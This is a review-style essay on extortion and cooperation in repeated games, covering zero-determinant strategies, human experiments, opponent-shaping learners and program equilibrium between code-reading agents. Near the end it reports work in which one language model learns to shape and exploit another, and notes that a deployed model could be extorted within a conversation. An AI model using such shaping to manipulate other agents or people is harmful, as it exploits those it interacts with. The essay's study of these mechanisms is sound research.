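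The extortioners' advantage lasts only if their population adapts much more slowly than the one it plays against. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts that each interact with their own population of microbes. When hosts and microbes evolved at similar rates, neither extorted the other. When the microbes evolved faster, their payoffs rose at first, but then the hosts evolved extortionate strategies and the microbes ended up cooperating. Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. Neither side needs to model the other, because the microbes finish adjusting before the hosts change their strategy, just as an opponent adjusts to a player who keeps a fixed strategy.

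### Extortioners who recognise each other

An extortioner could also cooperate with other extortioners and extort everyone else. Adami and Hintze analyse this strategy for players who carry a recognisable tag. Their example uses an equalizer that holds opponents to an average payoff of 2, instead of an extortioner. Tagged equalizers drive out unconditional defectors if they start as more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to read the tag, and cooperate among themselves while defecting against its carriers, the equalizers need to start as more than 69%. For tagged χ = 3 extortioners, the threshold is zero if the defectors can't read the tag and one half if they can. Opponents could also copy the tag, so Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived.

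The extortioner has to know whether her opponent is of her own kind. She can learn this from a tag without knowing how he plays, how he learns or what he expects of her, so she doesn't need a theory of mind in Press and Dyson's sense. Without tags, she has to infer it from his moves, which requires remembering more than one round.

Lee and colleagues built a player that does this. For the first ten rounds, it picks whichever move will reveal most about the opponent's four probabilities of cooperating. Copies of the player recognise each other because they make the same probing moves. Three rounds are enough if nobody makes mistakes. With a 5% error rate, ten rounds were enough to identify 98% of generous players, the hardest kind to detect, but the player also mistook 10% of its own kind for strangers. In the simulations, it could invade all six rival strategies, including extortion and generosity,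 and none of them could invade it.

This method learns only the opponent's present strategy. Victims of extortion can use similar methods. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) estimates a player's four probabilities from the record of a match and measures how far they are from the nearest extortionate strategy. This works for players with any length of memory.

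### People against extortionate programs

Extortion might still work on a person who faces one extortioner and has nobody to copy. For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The harsher extortioner had an extortion factor of 3. Its cooperation probabilities were (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforce the same payoff relation as the χ = 3 strategy above. In a long match against it, a student who always cooperated would have averaged 19 cents a round, and the program 37.

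The program beat the students but earned only 19.2 cents a round, while the students' total earnings work out at about 12.8 cents a round. The more generous of the two generous programs earned 23.7 cents, and its opponents earned about 28. Overall, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners went from 30.3% to 39.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a third of the students playing them refused to cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

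The students could have been trying to make their opponent relent, since the experimenters did not tell them that it was a program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the instructions said only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds". More than half said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. But they also cooperated 81.1% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. Someone who mostly copies the opponent's last move will end up refusing an extortioner even without a theory of mind, as tit for tat does.

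Hilbe and colleagues considered whether 60 rounds were too few for students to learn that cooperating would earn them more. They doubted that this explained the difference, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the generous programs began by cooperating and always cooperated again after mutual cooperation. A student who merely reciprocated could therefore settle into cooperation without learning anything about the program.

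In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play the same χ = 3 extortioner or its generous counterpart for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. They told half the students that they were facing a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent.

| Rounds | Did students know it was a program? | Which program scored more? |
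|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, 2.94 to 2.26 |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 60 | No | Generous |

In the long matches where students knew, they cooperated with the extortioner 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. In the long matches where students did not know, cooperation with the extortioner fell over time.

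This is close to a direct test of theory of mind. A fixed program cannot change its strategy, so students who know they are playing one have no strategic reason to refuse to be extorted. With that knowledge, they behaved roughly as Press and Dyson's adaptive player would, provided they had enough time to learn.

But Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, because students learned at the same time that their opponent was a machine and that it would not change. The phrase "fixed opponent" is also ambiguous, since it could mean an opponent who never changes strategy or the same opponent throughout. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need to pit people against a person bound to a fixed rule, or against a program that they know can revise its strategy.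 Wang and colleagues ask whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the way they treat a computer.

Later experiments from Milinski's group studied extortion between people. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), pairs played 49 rounds, and in some groups players could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Extortioners in those groups earned more than their partners but, before the bonus, less than generous players in the groups without one. Their partners often retaliated by defecting, which puts pressure on an extortioner only to the extent that she cares about the points she loses. The extortioners became no more cooperative in the last 19 rounds, and with the bonus included, extortion paid.

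Extortion also paid when one player had power over the other. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could have a partner replaced. The 13 who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, even though they cooperated in 59% of rounds and the extortioners in only 37%. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people also tried to extort each other, but they succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

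### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Y can also reverse the roles by keeping his own strategy fixed and leaving X to adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner's score against it falls whenever she raises the extortion ratio, χ, and does not depend on φ, a scaling factor that leaves that ratio unchanged.

A generous strategy is one example. Suppose Y's has a factor of 3 and X extorts with χ = 3. Her gain above 1 must be three times his, and his shortfall below 3 must be three times hers. The only scores that satisfy both conditions are 2.5 for her and 1.5 for him. For other values of χ, the scores are:

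| χ | X's average if Y is generous | Y's average if he is generous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

Raising χ increases X's score when Y always cooperates but lowers it here, so an X who adjusts χ to improve her score will reduce χ towards 1. Switching to another kind of strategy does not help her either. If she averaged more than 3, Y's strategy would make him average more than 3 as well, but their averages cannot add up to more than 6.

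Chen and Fu found that every zero-determinant strategy with a baseline above the mutual-defection payoff is unbending, as are some strategies outside that family. Win-stay, lose-shift, which does well in populations, is not unbending with the usual payoffs, because X gets more from it as she raises χ. It is unbending only if *T* + *S* is less than 2*P*, and then it also outscores the extortioner.

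An unbending Y scores less for as long as X keeps extorting. Against χ = 3, he averages 1.5 instead of the 1.91 he could get by always cooperating. If X never adapts, he takes this loss in every round and gains nothing from it. His fixed strategy works on an adaptive X for the same reason that hers works on an adaptive Y, and neither strategy needs a theory of mind.

When both players adapt, who gets their way depends partly on how fast each one adapts. Chen and Fu modelled this case too, and found that unbending players could bring about fairness even when they learned quickly, as long as they kept some of their unbending traits. But against some fixed unbending strategies, an adaptive X who can change more than just χ may end up always defecting, depending on where she starts.

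### When everyone in a population is learning

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study populations in which every player adapts. They simulated 2,500 players of a donation game whose benefit is twice its cost. Each player cooperates with one probability after the other player cooperates and with another after the other player defects. At every step, each player adjusts these two probabilities slightly, in the direction that would most improve her average score against the whole population. Her learning rate determines the size of the adjustment. She does not consider that the others are also learning.

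When a player cooperates more often, her opponent does too, by an amount that depends on the difference between his probability of cooperating after she cooperates and his probability after she defects. If cooperating costs a player 0.5 and gives the other player 1, she gains from cooperating more when this difference is more than 0.5 and loses when it is less.

When all players learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied around the same average, the population ended up close to generous tit for tat, which always reciprocates cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, players first almost stopped forgiving. With varied rates, the fast learners also became less willing to reciprocate cooperation, but some slow learners had hardly changed by then. These slow learners made cooperation profitable for the rest, who became more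 cooperative and then more forgiving.

Some of the strategies at this unforgiving stage are, in effect, extortionate. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund show that in the donation game a player extorts if she never cooperates after a defection and reciprocates cooperation with a probability between the cost-benefit ratio (here 0.5) and 1. A probability of 5/7, for example, gives an extortion factor of 3. Such strategies help cooperation to spread and are then replaced, as in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. However, Wolfe and Plotkin's players all keep revising their strategies, so none of them is an extortioner who keeps a fixed strategy while her opponent adapts.

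Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether cooperation would last by disturbing populations that had reached generous tit for tat. In 500 simulations of each kind of population, those with varied learning rates always returned to full reciprocity, while those with uniform rates never did. Adding a little random noise to the learning process also led uniform populations to cooperate, but two noisy learners playing only each other still ended in mutual defection.

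## The claim that predicting how an opponent learns wins concessions

Wolfe and Plotkin's players all adapt, but none of them considers that the others are adapting too. A player who does can choose her moves to influence what her opponent learns, which machine-learning researchers call opponent shaping. She gives up points now so that he learns to play in a way that benefits her later. To do this deliberately, she needs to know something about how he revises his strategy. Press and Dyson's X doesn't need this knowledge.

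Researchers developed opponent shaping mostly to find a route to cooperation. When two programs learn the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by trial and error and each treats the other as fixed, they usually end in mutual defection. Such a program is called a naive learner, and it is the same as Press and Dyson's adaptive player.

Most of the experiments use payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, or of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Adding 3 to each payoff in the first set, or 1 to each in the second, gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. On this scale, mutual defection is worth 1 and mutual cooperation is worth 2. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores below use this scale unless the text gives other payoffs.

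### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let *x* stand for X's probabilities of cooperating, *y* for Y's, and *V*<sub>X</sub> and *V*<sub>Y</sub> for the scores that result. A naive X works out how her score would change if she altered *x* slightly while *y* stayed the same, and takes a small step in the direction that raises it. An X who uses LOLA assumes that Y is about to take such a step himself, and tries to raise the score she will have after he has taken it. Her rule is

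change in *x* = δ · ∂*V*<sub>X</sub>/∂*x* + δη · (∂*V*<sub>X</sub>/∂*y*) · (∂²*V*<sub>Y</sub>/∂*x*∂*y*)

where δ sets the size of her steps and η the size of his. The first term is the naive learner's update. In the second term, ∂*V*<sub>X</sub>/∂*y* measures how much X gains when Y changes his strategy, and ∂²*V*<sub>Y</sub>/∂*x*∂*y* measures how a change in her strategy alters his incentive to change his. Their product tells her which changes in her own play will lead him to learn something that benefits her.

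Take a simple case with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. X cooperates with probability *p* after Y has cooperated and never after he has defected, while Y cooperates at random in a fraction *y* of rounds. Their average scores are

*V*<sub>X</sub> = 1 + 4*y* − *py* − *py*²

*V*<sub>Y</sub> = 1 + 4*py* − *y* − *py*²

Suppose *p* and *y* are both 1/2. Raising *p* lowers X's score at a rate of *y* + *y*² = 0.75, because she cooperates more often and Y's play hasn't changed yet. A naive X would therefore lower *p*. But a higher *p* also makes cooperating more attractive to Y, because it raises the slope of his score in *y* at a rate of 4 − 2*y* = 3. X's score in turn rises with *y* at a rate of 4 − *p* − 2*py* = 3. The second term is therefore 9η (times δ), and X raises *p* if η is more than 1/12. If Y learns more slowly than that, X gains less from one step of his learning than she loses by raising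 *p*.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA players averaged 1.94 and learned to play tit for tat about 81% of the time, while two naive learners averaged 1.02. When a LOLA player met a naive learner, she got 1.72 and he got 1.46. She came out ahead, but both did better than a pair of naive learners. Modelling the opponent one level deeper, by assuming that he uses LOLA, did not help. A player who did this got 1.83 against a LOLA player, who got 1.86, while two ordinary LOLA players got 1.96 each in the same test.

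The exact form of LOLA requires Y's payoffs, his current probabilities and his learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens when a player has to estimate the opponent's strategy from his moves, using the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if he takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. LOLA players with full access to the opponent's strategy took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the strategy, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

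### Looking many steps ahead

LOLA accounts only for the opponent's next step. In the example above, if X could choose *p* once and wait until Y had finished learning, she would do best with *p* = 1/2. Y's score then keeps rising until he cooperates in every round, when he averages 1.5 and she averages 4. A higher *p* would give him more than he needs, while a lower one would make him stop short of full cooperation, and she would lose more than she saved. Her gain above the mutual-defection payoff is six times his, so a far-sighted shaper has a reason to extort even if she doesn't know Press and Dyson's work.

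Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a program that discovers this by trial and error. Their method, M-FOS, treats a series of matches as one larger game, in which each of X's moves is her strategy for one match. Y then updates his own strategy, and the next match begins. X's score is her total over 100 of these updates, and a general-purpose optimisation method searches for the way of choosing strategies that maximises this total. X is given no model of how Y learns, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments she sees both players' current probabilities before she chooses.

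M-FOS averaged 2.49 against a naive learner, which averaged 0.86. In the same tests, LOLA got only 1.70 to the naive learner's 1.48, even though it had an exact model of how its opponent learned. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA did worse because it looks only one step ahead.

The naive learner's 0.86 is less than it could have earned by always defecting. No fixed strategy can hold an opponent below that payoff once the opponent has found its best reply. M-FOS did so by changing strategy as the learner learned. It played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between something close to extortion and outright defection, while the learner's updates kept adjusting to what M-FOS had just been doing.

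To check this explanation, Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and calculates the best reply before each match. M-FOS could no longer profit from a delay in the opponent's reaction, but it still averaged 2.29 by learning a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion. Knowing M-FOS's strategy perfectly didn't protect the opponent, just as knowing X's strategy doesn't protect Y in Press and Dyson's paper.

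Lu and colleagues also reported that M-FOS could exploit LOLA, scoring 2.27 to LOLA's 0.91. They got this result with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and keeps the best. With their other optimisation method, which improves a single strategy in small steps, M-FOS and LOLA both scored about 1.97. Foerster and colleagues had warned that a wider search might find weaknesses in LOLA that small steps would miss.

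Two M-FOS players averaged 1.99 against each other and mostly played tit for tat. Lu and colleagues trained each player against naive learners at first, then gradually replaced them with another M-FOS player. They used this schedule because learning between two M-FOS players is unstable and depends heavily on where they start. The schedule also turned out to be a clue to why shapers cooperate.

### How two extortioners teach each other to cooperate

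Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain the cooperation in three steps. The best way to play against a naive learner is to extort him, so players who meet naive learners learn to extort. When two extortioners meet, each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more, so both become more cooperative. In a population that contains both naive learners and shapers, the naive learners continue to make it worth giving up constant defection, and the other shapers continue to make it worth giving up extortion.

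Meulemans and colleagues tested each step in a version of the game where scores can be calculated exactly. Shapers that started out always defecting learned to extort naive learners, and zero-determinant extortion strategies fitted the shapers' learned strategies much better than random ones. When two of these extortionate shapers then learned by playing each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation. Mixed groups of shapers and naive learners also ended up cooperating, but groups of only shapers kept defecting.

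The second step seems to contradict the earlier result that two fixed extortioners both average the mutual-defection payoff. The difference is that these players can revise their strategies. Take two players who use the χ = 3 strategy with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After mutual defection, neither ever cooperates again. Now suppose that X cooperates once anyway, and that both otherwise follow their rules until they are back in mutual defection. Let *G*<sub>X</sub> and *G*<sub>Y</sub> be the points they can expect to gain over constant defection in the meantime. Y has followed his rule throughout, so

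*G*<sub>Y</sub> = 3*G*<sub>X</sub>

X has departed from hers by one act of cooperation, which leaves her 1/φ = 26 points short of three times his gain:

*G*<sub>X</sub> = 3*G*<sub>Y</sub> − 26

The solution is *G*<sub>X</sub> = 3.25 and *G*<sub>Y</sub> = 9.75. X gains by making the first move, although Y gains three times as much.

When two extortioners play each other and both are still learning, each finds that cooperating after mutual defection raises her own score, so she does it more often. A fixed extortioner never learns this. Each learner therefore adapts and gives in to the other's extortion while extorting the other herself.

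This explains how they get out of mutual defection, but if both then forgave everything, defecting would become profitable again. They also need a reason to keep rewarding cooperation and withholding their own after defection. In a mixed group, the naive learners provide that reason, because an agent that cooperated unconditionally would teach them to defect.

However, Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA look further ahead and showed that learning alone is not enough. Two LOLA players cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but both scored poorly when they looked 20 steps ahead. When the researchers froze one of the 20-step strategies and trained a new naive learner against it, the strategy extorted him, so the players had not gone back to defecting unconditionally. Each LOLA player was extorting an imaginary opponent who would have given in after 20 steps of learning, and took too little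 account of her real opponent, who was also an extortioner. Adding a term for her immediate interest against the real opponent improved the scores.

Meulemans and colleagues also extended the result to neural networks that see only a history of moves. In this setting it is hard to work out which of X's moves influenced Y. A naive learner usually updates after a batch of parallel matches, so a single move by X has little effect on the update, but the update changes how the learner plays in every later match. The learning rule of Meulemans and colleagues therefore credits each move with later scores from the whole batch and gives the current match correspondingly less weight. Networks trained this way, with naive learners as three quarters of their opponents, extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, though they had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.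 When trained with the M-FOS rule, which gives the current match too much weight, the same networks ended up defecting.

### Agents that adapt during a match

M-FOS and the method of Meulemans and colleagues divide the players into naive learners, who update often, and shapers, who update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are small neural networks that remember the current match, so they can adjust their behaviour during it while their weights, the numbers that training changes, stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. It allows the same agent to be a naive learner within a match and a shaper over the course of training.

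A match lasted 100 rounds. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against random memory-one players, which never learned. The experimenters randomly drew each memory-one player's four probabilities, plus a fifth for the opening move. The agents had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, A2C, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher scores than expected. The other was their own method, in which a network learns to predict a whole match, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice slightly towards the move with the better predicted score. Neither method includes a model of how the opponent learns. Agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate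 with each other with both methods.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one stage at a time. They first trained an agent only against random players. By the end, it could work out within a match what kind of player it faced and switch to the best reply. They froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by rewarding it just enough during the match to keep it cooperating. The extortioner averaged about 1.9 with the predictive method, more than its victim but slightly less than the 2 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. It averaged about 2.25 with A2C, though its play was irregular and looked more like a trick suited to one victim.

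Finally, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Within a match, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training reinforced the change until both cooperated. Only the predictive method produced this result reliably. With A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

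They also ran two variations on the mixed pool, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, they removed the random players, so each agent trained only against another learner. Without a variety of opponents, it had no reason to learn to adapt during a match. For the predictive method, this variation also removed matches between random memory-one players from the initial training data, so it changed two things.

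In the other variation, they kept the random players but told each agent whom it was facing. Against a random player, the agent received that player's five probabilities before the first round. Against another learner, it received a marker identifying the opponent as a learner. Cooperation disappeared because the agents no longer had to infer anything. An agent that has a random player's probabilities can choose its best reply at once, and it can learn a separate way of playing against learners. In those matches, it doesn't have to adjust to what the opponent does. If neither agent adjusts, neither can earn anything later by cooperating now, so both defect.

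Without the marker, the agent has to begin every match ready to adapt, including matches against other learners. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, but it also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. The agents that knew more about their opponents therefore did worse. But the marker only identified an opponent as a learner, so the result does not show what would happen if the agents could read each other's full strategy.

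### When both players assume that the other is naive

LOLA assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, one that learns but doesn't try to shape what others learn. This is false when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". Each player expects to influence what the other learns without having to adapt in return.

This assumption does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a lot in Chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, the one who swerves gets −1, and both get −100 if they crash. LOLA players learn to go straight after almost any start, because a naive learner will respond by swerving. When two LOLA players meet, both hold out for the other to yield, like Schelling's two bargainers whose letters crossed in the post. They averaged −85.96, so they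 must have crashed in roughly 86% of rounds.

M-FOS, which is better at predicting opponents, also lost to LOLA in Chicken, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. M-FOS started from a random strategy, and by the time it could act, LOLA was already going straight, so predicting LOLA accurately gave M-FOS a reason to swerve. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening strategy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

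Repairing LOLA by having X model Y as a LOLA player leads to an infinite regress, because Y must then model X as a LOLA player, and so on. *COLA* looks for a pair of learning rules in which each player's assumption about the other is correct. *LOQA* (2024), another proposal in the same line, describes SOS as a mix of LOLA and a more stable rule with convergence guarantees. M-FOS avoids the regress because it has no explicit model of the opponent's learning, but it then depends on the schedule of opponents it trains against. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits opponents after training against naive learners and reciprocates after training against itself.

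### Different speeds and small games

LOLA can come out ahead of a naive learner who updates as often as it does. In most of the later experiments, though, the player who wins concessions changes more slowly than the one who makes them. M-FOS revises how it chooses strategies only after its opponent has updated 100 times. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes a simpler related method, the Good Shepherd, which has no memory and keeps a single strategy until the opponent has completed a whole series of updates. This is almost exactly what Press and Dyson's X does when she goes to lunch, except that the Good Shepherd then checks whether another strategy would have worked better.

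Weis and colleagues' result still depends on two speeds of learning, although they don't need to assign different speeds to different agents. An agent adapts to its opponent within 100 rounds, while its weights change over many thousands of matches. The extortion works because the victim adjusts quickly during the match and the extortioner trains slowly. It is less clear what would happen if agents could change their basic approach as quickly as their opponents could respond to it.

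Each match in that experiment also has a fixed length of 100 rounds. Agents who knew this and reasoned backwards from the last round would defect throughout. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for networks as small as theirs to behave as if the match had no end. More capable agents might notice the fixed end, so cooperation could break down for a reason unrelated to extortion.

Most of the evidence comes from games with two players and two moves. The main exceptions are the Coin Game and CleanUp-lite, which Meulemans and colleagues tested on a grid of 20 squares. In CleanUp-lite, the players collect apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and each can temporarily freeze the other. Shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, although the naive learners scored higher than they did against agents trained by other methods. When two shapers played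 each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. The pattern of extortion and cooperation seen in the simpler games also appeared here, but CleanUp-lite is itself a small game with clear payoffs.

### Language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping between language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, played by producing a single letter for each move. One copy was a naive learner that saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other was a shaper that also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated after its opponent had updated five times.

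With the payoffs used, two naive learners averaged 1.00 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. The result was similar when the opponent started out less cooperative, though the shaper took longer to stop cooperating. Giving a naive learner the running count of outcomes did not turn it into a shaper, so the advantage didn't come from the extra information alone.

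This goes beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. An extorted player does best by cooperating, but this naive learner could have scored at least 1 by defecting and failed to learn to do so, possibly because a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting and has little chance to discover that it gives a higher score. The result may therefore depend on how this learner explores as well as on the shaper's skill.

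Shaping also helped both players in some games. In the Stag Hunt, where both do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each. In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it preferred mutual cooperation. The shaper then led the naive learner to cooperate too, and the naive learner averaged 2.86.

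Only one of the two models in these experiments is a shaper, so the experiments don't test whether two language models that both try to extort would end up cooperating. The models also couldn't talk to each other, and Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that negotiation or stated intentions might change the outcome. They warn that opponents with no access to a model's code or weights could exploit it if it continues to train on its own interactions.

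Weis and colleagues used much smaller networks that were not language models, but they expect their mechanism to matter for large models, which already adapt to their context and train on very varied material. They regard this as a promising route to cooperation, but it would also let someone extort such a model within a single conversation, without waiting for its developer to retrain it.

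## The claim that agents who read each other's code can cooperate safely

The learning agents in the previous section needed many rounds to influence each other, but two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. With the right code, neither risks cooperating while the other defects. The researchers who developed this idea wanted a firmer basis for Hofstadter's older argument for superrational cooperation.

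### Hofstadter's argument and the objections to it

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's summary of an argument for cooperation between two perfectly rational players who each know everything about the game and about the other's rationality. Howard compares the players to two good students doing the same sum. Just as the students get the same answer, the players make the same choice, so either both cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 1. Each player should therefore cooperate.

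Letting the players randomise doesn't change this. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = 1. With a temptation payoff of 10 instead of 5, it would be highest when *p* = 2/3.

The standard objection to Hofstadter's argument is that the players choose separately, so each gets more by defecting whatever the other does. Their similarity makes one player's choice good evidence of the other's, but neither choice affects the other. Hofstadter claimed only that the same reasoning leads both players to the same answer. Decision theorists still disagree about whether that is enough to justify cooperating. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what a choice is evidence of, recommends cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent.

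In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore raised a different objection, that a rational player has to cope with opponents who don't reason as he does. He compared a player who ignores this to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. A superrational player who mistakes a conventional one for his own kind gets 0. Binmore also suggested that players who are machines could exchange descriptions of their programs before the game. He still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but others used the exchange to argue that it could be rational.

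### How readable code links the two choices

In a program game, X's program receives Y's as input before it picks a move, so if Y submits a different program, X's may make a different move. The case for defection compared Y's two moves with X's move held fixed, so it no longer settles which program Y should submit. Neither program has to move first, because the code of both is final before either runs.

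Let *U*<sub>X</sub>(*p*, *q*) be X's payoff when she submits program *p* and Y submits program *q*. A pair (*p*\*, *q*\*) is a program equilibrium if

*U*<sub>X</sub>(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≥ *U*<sub>X</sub>(*p*, *q*\*) for every program *p* that X could submit,

and if the same holds for Y. The definition assumes that every program eventually stops and outputs a move. Preston McAfee studied this setting in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein covered it in a 1998 book on bounded rationality. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

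Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when agents can read each other's code. If X submits a program that defects regardless of Y's code, Y can do no better than submit the same program. But cooperative equilibria now exist as well.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's text with its own. If they are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. (A program can contain a full description of its own text, by a standard technique known as quining.)

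If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If Y submits anything else, X's program defects, so Y gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. A defector can't exploit CliqueBot either, because CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves defect even when the difference in text is trivial. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make both defect, though the comment doesn't change what the program does. McAfee and Howard came up with the same rule independently. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his version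 in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance. That relies on prior coordination, which superrational players are supposed to do without. LaVictoire and colleagues wanted programs that could determine whom to cooperate with without such a list.

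The obvious way to predict an opponent's move is to run its program. If both programs do this, X's program runs Y's, which runs X's again, and so on, so neither ever makes a move.

### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can express claims such as "this program cooperates with that one" and "this claim has a proof".

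No opponent can exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates too, and as long as the axioms prove only true statements, the opponent does cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. This looks like another infinite regress, in which both searches fail and both programs defect. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% predicted defection (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022).

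The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate", and write □C for "C has a proof". Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove □C → C (if C has a proof, then C is true), they also prove C.

The condition in Löb's theorem is demanding, and most statements don't meet it. No consistent system can prove "if it has a proof, it is true" about every statement, though one might expect any sensible system to do so. For example, proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means proving that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

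C does meet it, because of how FairBot works. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so C would be true. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, and the axioms can prove it. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Coding sentences as numbers makes this kind of self-reference possible.
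2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof and so establish that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this gives C. A proof of Ψ would therefore lead to a proof of C.
3. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
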